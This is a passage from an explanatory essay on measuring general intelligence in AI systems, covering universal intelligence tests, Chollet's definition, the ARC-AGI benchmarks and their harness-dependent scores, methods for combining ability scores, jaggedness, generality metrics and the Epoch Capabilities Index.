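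*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a prototype test that uses sampling to avoid computing K. If you choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, a particular 3-bit program comes up one time in 8 and a particular 10-bit program one time in 1,024, which are the weights in the formula. A tester can therefore generate random programs, run each one as an environment for a limited time and average the agent's rewards. Legg and Veness used the test to compare several artificial agents. The results still depend on the programming language they sampled from.

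José Hernández-Orallo had already applied similar mathematics in the late 1990s to something closer to an ordinary intelligence test. His C-test asks for the next letter in a series. An easy item is a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between the series a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g, so the next letter is g. An item's difficulty depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the series, with a penalty for running time. The penalty makes difficulty possible to calculate, because the search can stop running slow programs.

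The C-test sets each item's difficulty in advance, without counting how many people fail it. Its weakness is that the test-taker only makes predictions and never has to explore, act or choose a goal.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe added interaction in their 2010 anytime test. The test starts with very simple environments, then moves to more complex ones when the agent does well and simpler ones when it does badly. An examiner can stop the test at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The environments are balanced so that random actions earn an average reward of zero, and the agent's actions never stop mattering.

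In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, an elementary learning algorithm, and the two did about equally well. Few people would conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. Simple, randomly generated environments probably contain little of the structure that people are good at using, which suggests that a test can be too neutral to detect the abilities we care about.

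### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticizes ordinary tests because a developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, and the system may be useless at anything else. Chollet therefore separates skill from intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new situations differ from those it has already met.

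The core of his formula, for one task, is a fraction:

efficiency = G / (P + E)

A system's efficiency at learning a task is G/(P + E), where G is the difficulty of generalising from the system's training to the test, P is the relevant knowledge it started with and E is the relevant experience it needed. The full formula averages this ratio over tasks and over different ways of training the system. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new board game, with G = 0.8 and P = 2 for both, but one needed 2 units of experience and the other 38. Their efficiencies are 0.8/4 = 0.2 and 0.8/40 = 0.02, so the first is ten times as efficient.

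Chollet defines all of these quantities by program length, so his formula, like Legg and Hutter's, is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine. He disagrees with them about universality because he thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks. He thinks a test of general AI should use the human range and assume knowledge similar to what people start with.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just learning efficiency, though it accepts that learning efficiency is a sign of intelligence. A retired judge who learns new skills slowly may still reason very well about a difficult case, but that ability would add little to the judge's score on Chollet's measure.

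### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A typical rule might be to delete every shape except the largest. The puzzles draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can touch or contain one another. They use no language or facts learned at school.

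The design is meant to hold P and E in Chollet's fraction roughly constant. Every test-taker needs the same basic knowledge and gets the same few examples. Because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering earlier puzzles should not help much.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did little better until developers let systems adapt or reason at length during the test. In 2024 one team reached 53.5% by briefly retraining its model on each puzzle's examples, and OpenAI's first reasoning models also made large gains. By November 2026 several leading models scored 98.5%, so the test no longer separates them.

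ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning or involve rules that interact. An average puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% that spring, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. That score is for a medium-effort version because the more expensive ones mostly timed out. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

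Some of this progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation says a developer could do this without seeing any private puzzles, by having a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, checking the answers by machine, and training on the correct reasoning, perhaps millions of times. It suspects that something like this has happened, accidentally or deliberately. Its evidence is a passage in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test.

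That shows familiarity with the format but doesn't show how much the familiarity raised the score. It still weakens the claim that a high score reflects learning from a few examples. A model that has seen a million similar puzzles has a large P, which the percentage of correct answers doesn't show.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, infer how the game works and what counts as winning, and carry out a plan. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

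The designers kept letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go" out of the games. Apart from some easy opening levels, they rejected any level that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games were different enough, they wrote one program that could play both. If it was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, they judged the games too similar. This test applies Legg and Hutter's idea of complexity as program length on a scale where people can do the calculation.

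Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation, usually known as ARC Prize, uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. Official documents are inconsistent about which games are harder. The paper describes the private games as more difficult, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

Scores reward efficiency as well as success. For each level, the score is

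S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is a human baseline. (The paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%.) A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 would get 1%. In practice testers stop a system at five times the human number of actions.

A game's score is an average of its level scores, each weighted by its level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1 and level 3 three times as much. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. A system that finishes all five but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Fast partial success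 can therefore score higher than slow complete success, which follows from Chollet's definition but would surprise anyone who reads the score as the share of games won.

### Scores and test setups

At launch, the best model on the semi-private games was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for two models released soon after. Scores then rose very quickly, partly because testers changed how they connected the models to the games.

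In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained what had gone wrong with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest parts of that record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories instead of cutting them off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

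Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he disallows setups designed for the test or containing knowledge of it, but allows general settings open to all customers. ARC Prize now reports two results for a model where it can. One uses the standard setup, which is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the provider adapter, which relies on the company's own system for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories.

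The table combines ARC Prize's published results with standard-setup figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
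| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Even the top-ranked model depends on the setup, changing from GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter to Fable 5.2 without it. ARC Prize also runs each configuration only once. If a model's scores on the 55 games had a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of its average would be 35/√55, or nearly 5 points, so small differences between models would be weak evidence that one is better.

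Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticises many September news reports, including her own publication's, for comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter, while Sol's came from the standard setup. With the standard setup for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months.

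The headline of that article goes too far, though, because the adapter only stores reasoning and the model still has to produce reasoning worth storing. ARC Prize's own figures show how much the standard setup was holding GPT-6 Astra back. The model scored 96.7% with the adapter, even at the lowest reasoning setting, and never passed 62.7% with the standard setup. People remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter probably matches the conditions of the human tests more closely. The standard setup instead measures how well a model manages when it has to write down everything it will need later, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do that too.

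A setup can also contribute much more than memory. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 99% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using Claude models whose weights they had not changed. Their software makes a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. When a game scored below 80%, they ran it again with a stronger model and kept the better result, which raises the total score. They also used only the public games.

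Specialised software of this kind may not carry over to new games. In the foundation's early trials, a setup from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game the setup had not been built for, but left the score at 0% on another. This is why the official results exclude such systems.

### What the passes show

ARC Prize's annual competition has a different purpose and allows specialised systems, which must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2026 and that the best reached 91.25%, compared with a top score of 24% a year earlier. The winning score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%.

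Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. It uses a compressed open model from Alibaba. In the games, its agents try short batches of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component. These choices are good engineering, but they mean that the score partly measures the engineer's skill.

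Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% on the same type of puzzle, yet it could write programs, translate and answer scientific questions, while a model as small as the first would fail at most of these tasks. The system with less general ability therefore scored much higher, which supports the concern in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

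The success of general-purpose models on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence, because the games are private and the models were not supposed to have been prepared for them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself notes, in a shorthand it had made up, on where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that AI systems would still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

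Chollet's definition covers more than efficiency in actions. The score counts only experience within a game, not what the model learned in training, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would look like a quick learner. ARC Prize relies on the novelty of its private games to prevent this, and its analysis of Astra doesn't try to measure how much related training the model had. The score also leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

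ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the model's symbolic notes but thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Both judgements seem right to me about the games' scope, and Epoch AI's tests of real work suggest the same.

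The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Each version tests what current systems can't yet do, which keeps the tests useful but leaves the series without a common unit. In July 2026, the same family of models scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Neither score can be converted into the other, and a ten-point gain on one test doesn't show how large a gain to expect on the other.

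### How far ARC depends on people

Human ability affects the ARC tests at several stages. The designers choose puzzles that need only the basic knowledge people share, and they discard those that too few people can solve. For ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the score itself is just the percentage of correct answers. The ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula also includes human performance, h, which defines a score of 100%.

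ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation measured h. The foundation paid members of the public to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco, where they tried unfamiliar games without instructions. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Originally, h was the second-best player's action count, but in at least one level a lucky early choice could decide who came second.

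The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games but, as with ARC-AGI-2, that figure doesn't describe a typical person. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

*momom2's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the launch comparison of 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. The complaint is fair about the 100%, since the designers kept the games people could solve and took the baseline from those who succeeded. It doesn't explain away the gap, because a human score of 48% would still be far above 1%. By November the comparison had reversed. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, well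 above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, though the two figures come from different sets of games.

momom2 also objects that the scoring hides performance above the human level. Astra illustrates this. It used about half as many actions as the baseline, but a game's score stops at 100%, so a later model that needed only a quarter as many would get the same result.

ARC Prize already has the data for a scale without that ceiling. For each game, it estimates the fewest actions a player who already knew the rules would need to win. Suppose that number is 8 for some level, the human baseline is 20 and a system takes 10. The system gets the maximum score on the present scale. Measured against the best possible play, it scores 8/10, or 80%, and the median person scores 8/20, or 40%. No first-time player could reliably reach 100%, because learning the rules takes some actions. But the unit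 would then be based on the game, and people would be scored against it just as systems are.

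## Combining separate abilities into one figure

People who want to rank systems or decide whether one counts as AGI usually ask for a single figure instead of a capability profile. The answer they get can depend on how the scores are combined. On the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, GPT-5 scores 57% by the ordinary average but 0% by the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero.

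### Averaging rules

GPT-5's ten scores, each out of 1, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The zero is for long-term memory storage. The ordinary average belongs to a family called the generalised mean:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores and p is an exponent. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. For p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. For p = 0.5, the square roots of GPT-5's scores average 0.70, and squaring that gives 0.49, or 49%.

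Lowering p gives weak scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all the scores. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and it approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. The right-hand column of this table shows what the result would be if GPT-5 scored 0.3 for memory storage and its other scores stayed the same.

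| Rule | p | GPT-5 | With 0.3 for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 57% | 60% |
| Generalised mean | 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0% | 30% |

A system with 0.5 on every ability gets 50% under all five rules. It scores below GPT-5 under the arithmetic mean and slightly above it when p is 0.5, so the choice of exponent determines which of the two looks closer to AGI.

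Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one exponent by averaging over all of them from −1 to 1:

coherence = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

A system with even abilities keeps its score as p falls, while an uneven one loses most of it. Fourati calculates a coherence of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, using an earlier set of scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

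The 24% depends heavily on how the calculation treats GPT-5's zero. Negative exponents would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor that is effectively a millionth of full marks. This is why the paper gives GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% and not 0%. With the current scores, the same floor gives a coherence of about 23%, but a floor of 1% gives about 36%. The evidence can't show which floor is right, because a zero only means that GPT-5 missed the lowest threshold for earning points.

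Fourati also simulates the improvement in the right-hand column of the table. This improvement raises coherence from about 23% to 54%, whereas adding the same 0.3 to GPT-5's speed score would raise it only to about 25%. Fourati considers this sensitivity to the weakest ability a merit of the measure, but it also means that one doubtful score of zero can more than halve the result.

### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

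An arithmetic mean lets a high score in one ability offset a low score in another. Fourati argues that general intelligence doesn't allow this kind of offsetting. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and learning depends on lasting memory. Engineers similarly find that the weakest component can limit a whole machine. On this view, a system that fails completely at an essential ability isn't general, however high its average.

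Fourati also points out that the coherence scores resemble results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and later models have scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. A match with one year's results could easily be a coincidence.

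The score under a strict rule also depends on how finely testers divide the list. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, although it earned nothing for one part, adapting to changing rules. Fourati recalculates this ability from its five parts and gets 19% with a weighted geometric mean and 5% with an unweighted one. Hearing falls from 60% to almost nothing. Fourati concludes that even 24% overstates GPT-5's general competence. But almost any system or person will fail something if the parts are small enough, so a strict rule needs a good argument that every item on the list is essential.

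Helen Keller's case shows how hard that argument is to make. Keller, deaf and blind from early childhood, earned a university degree and wrote several books. Her scores for vision and hearing would be near zero, which would bring her geometric mean over these ten abilities close to zero, yet few people would deny that she had general intelligence. She could do so much partly because she used touch and language for things other people do by sight and hearing.

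Whether one ability can replace another depends on the task. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success with one ability and an independent 10% chance with another. It succeeds 9% of the time on a task that requires both abilities and 91% of the time on a task where either is enough, so the average of 50% is far from its success rate on either task.

A sensible compromise is to apply a strict rule only to the abilities a task requires. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) does roughly this with a soft minimum, a smooth formula whose result stays close to the lowest value. A weak ability then lowers the predicted result only on tasks that need it.

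A single total can still be useful if the user chooses the weights. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that providers should report performance by task category so that each organisation can reweight the results for its own work. Suppose model A scores 90% at programming and 30% at reading charts, and model B scores 70% at both. B leads 70% to 60% with equal weights, but A leads 78% to 70% for a firm whose work is 80% programming and 20% reading charts.

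### Jaggedness

These rules disagree so much because current models are jagged, meaning that they do some tasks easily but can't do others that look similar. O'Toole's note *Phrase* (2026) traces the term to a 2023 paper co-written by Ethan Mollick, which described a "jagged technological frontier" between the two kinds of task. The researcher Andrej Karpathy began to use "jagged intelligence" in 2024.

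The 2023 paper reported a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that such unevenness is local and hard to predict. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A profile of ten abilities does not show this local unevenness, because each score is an average over many tasks.

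In their 2026 study of the subject, Morris and colleagues define jaggedness by comparison with people. People are also better at some things than others, so a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts as smooth. The method takes a model's z-scores, which measure its distance from the human average on each task, and limits them to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one enormous strength doesn't dominate. It then calculates their standard deviation:

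J = √(Σ(z_i − z̄)² / N)

Here z_i is the limited z-score on task i, z̄ is the average of these scores and N is the number of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores were 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's were 2.29 and 0.47, which gives J = 0.91. The newer model did better on both tasks, and its scores were more even because it improved more on the puzzles.

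The index measures only unevenness, so a model that is two standard deviations below people at everything gets a perfect 0. Because z-scores are capped at 3, a model with z-scores of 4 and 12 would also get a J of 0, despite the large difference between them.

J also depends on the choice of human baseline. Morris and colleagues compare Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics results with those of people who took a difficult competition exam, and its puzzle results with those of a more general group. Against the general population, the model would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and its J would rise from 1.50 to 2.01. Morris and colleagues present these figures only to illustrate the method.

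Jaggedness also makes partial success hard to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that a system which outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. A specialised program could add missing handwriting recognition, but a system that can't learn from experience may need a different design.

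### Separating breadth from level

All these averages mix how widely a system succeeds with how difficult its successes are. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a separate number for each. A fully general agent, in their sense, solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. That level can be low, so an assistant that does a wide range of simple things and nothing else is general but not very capable.

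The method needs a difficulty h for each task and the agent's success rate ψ(h) at each difficulty. It does not need a list of abilities. Three formulas follow:

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)
- generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the success curve. Spread is zero when the curve is a perfect step and grows as the agent misses easier tasks and solves harder ones instead. The three agents in this example have the same capability on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

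| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves everything up to 4 and half of the tasks from 4 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Solves half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

The third agent might be a specialist that solves every problem in half of the subjects and none in the others. The measure detects this specialisation even if the tester never grouped the tasks by subject. To compare tests with different difficulty scales, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues convert generality to a range from −1 to 1, where 0 means that success is unrelated to difficulty.

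The method was applied to people, other animals and machines. In one comparison, 48 people and 12 programs were tested on letter series like those in the C-test. Two programs that searched for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people, because they solved difficult series of that type and failed on simple series of other types. On a set of mazes, the correlation between capability and generality among 496 people was only 0.03, which shows that the two numbers can provide different information.

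A high generality score applies only to the tasks tested. In one simple set of environments, for example, Q-learning programs had higher generality scores than people.

The score also depends on how testers define difficulty. For 419 programs that classified iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one definition and 0.11 with another. Definitions based on human effort would suit machines especially poorly. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for most people but trivial for a calculator, so a calculator would appear to solve hard tasks while failing easy ones. That is fair from a human point of view, but a definition based on computation could give a different result.

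### One general factor or several

Factor analysis, the method behind the CHC list of human abilities, is a way to estimate from test scores how many numbers are necessary. Researchers have applied it to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. In a 2023 analysis of language models, David Ilić found one general factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in another study that year, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

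The number of factors depends partly on which models and tests researchers include. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of its overall level and a separate talent for that test, and that the talents are unrelated and have a variance of 1. The correlation between the tests is then

r = v / (v + 1)

where v is the variance of the overall level. In a group of similar models with v = 0.25, the correlation is 0.2. In a group that mixes very small models with very large ones, v might be 9, and the correlation would be 0.9. A strong general factor appears in the second group and hardly any in the first, although the abilities work in the same way in both.

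Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also warn that AI developers can easily produce many versions of one specialised system, and that adding them all to the sample could change the factors so much that ordinary systems look like the specialists. Their measure avoids this problem if difficulty comes from the tasks themselves and not from other agents' results.

Epoch AI's Greg Burnham used principal components analysis, a related method that finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that two components explained most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. The first was roughly general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models tended to combine strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

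AI systems can show a strong general factor and still have jagged profiles. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, the AI systems' profiles differed in overall level but had broadly the same shape. Nearly all were strongest at language, factual memory and social understanding, and weakest at planning actions and keeping track of objects. One number can therefore rank such systems quite well, even though each is very uneven by human standards. Factor analysis would not reveal a weakness that all the models shared equally, such as a zero for long-term memory.

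### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many benchmarks on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's overall capability. A single benchmark can only distinguish models within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-4 is far more capable. An easy test might also fail to separate two strong models, because both could get nearly everything right.

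Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fit this formula to published results:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the steepness of that benchmark's curve. This is the usual success curve applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

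Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that took different sets of tests. Suppose α is 1 for three tests and the first has difficulty 0. Model X scores 88% on test 1, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on test 2, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model Y never took test 1, but it scores 73% on test 2, so its capability is 3. It scores 27% on test 3, so that test's difficulty is 4. The formula predicts that Y would score 95% on test 1 and that X would score 12% on test 3. With real data the results don't agree exactly, so a computer finds the values that fit best overall.

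The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons. Each model needs at least four results. If a model has several results on a benchmark from different settings, the index uses the highest, so it reflects a model's best performance more than what a typical user gets.

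The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places all other models relative to those two. These are some of the readings in Epoch AI's table for models released up to July 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
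| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The intervals for the last three models overlap almost completely, so the index doesn't show which of them is most capable. The long-term rise is much clearer. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest reading has increased by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

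Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace in the original data and found that the pace of progress roughly doubled around April 2024. However, the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. They therefore recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Two checks suggest that the index measures something real. In the original study, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, more than most single benchmarks. The horizons are now part of the index, so the same check would be less independent today. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Some of this agreement comes from the wide range of models, as in the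 factor-analysis example, but the correlation still shows that the broad ranking doesn't depend on one set of tests.

The index is less reliable for models with unusual strengths. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A highly specialised model can have a low general score and still be excellent in its own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* addresses this with separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. These scores help to compare models, but because of how Epoch AI calculates them, they can't show whether AI has progressed faster in one field than in another.

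The size of a point is harder to defend than the ranking. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection is correct, because if we replaced every C and D with e^C and e^D and changed the shape of the curve to match, the formula would predict exactly the same benchmark scores, but a steady rise would become an accelerating one. The readings therefore show that models have improved, but whether the rate is constant depends on the chosen curve.

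### Why readings change

A model's reading can change even if nobody tests it again, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported readings of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's later table lists 162.5 and 161.7. Both changes are well within the intervals but larger than the gap between the two models.

New results can change earlier capability estimates by changing the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. In the example with three tests, suppose later models do better than expected on test 3, and its estimated difficulty falls from 4 to 3.5. Model Y's 27% on that test now implies a capability of 2.5, while its result on test 2 still implies 3. The best fit is between the two, so Y's estimated capability falls even though its answers haven't changed.

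The two fixed models create another link between readings. Suppose that, before conversion to the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.8, GPT-5 has 2.6 and a newer model has 3.0. The newer model's reading is

130 + 20 × (3.0 − 1.8) / (2.6 − 1.8) = 160

If new evidence raises GPT-5's estimated capability to 2.65, GPT-5 still scores 150, but the newer model drops to about 158. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the fixed models have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

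The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the combined figure. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the questions and answers would be the same. They would prefer to use results on individual questions, but only totals are available for many benchmarks. They also say their collection probably leans towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning.

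Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that readings may shift slightly and addresses two other concerns about the data. Because developers may publish only their best results, Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Developers may also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI accepts that this could lead it to overestimate some models. When the index launched, readers asked how Epoch AI would handle old benchmarks becoming too easy. It replied in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it planned to keep the two fixed models and to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks to see how much the results depend on the selection.

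Small revisions are acceptable if they let us compare models that took different tests, as long as anyone who quotes a reading gives its date and interval. ADeLe avoids these revisions because Zhou and colleagues estimate each model's abilities from its own answers and the rated demands of the questions. But their method requires answers to thousands of individual questions, while the ECI can place an old model from four published scores.

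## Where basic general competence begins

Even if researchers agreed on how to combine a system's scores, they would still have to decide how good the result must be for the system to count as generally intelligent. Proposed minimums range from matching an unskilled person to mastering a long list of a well-educated adult's abilities. Some researchers say AI passed the threshold in 2023, some say it has not yet, and others say nobody should set one. The threshold has also mattered commercially, because until 2026 some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

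### Minimal AGI

In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Shane Legg said that a minimal AGI can do at least the "cognitive things people can typically do". He argued that a system below this level would still fail at things we expect of people. He also argued that a much higher threshold would exclude many people, even though we already regard people as generally intelligent.

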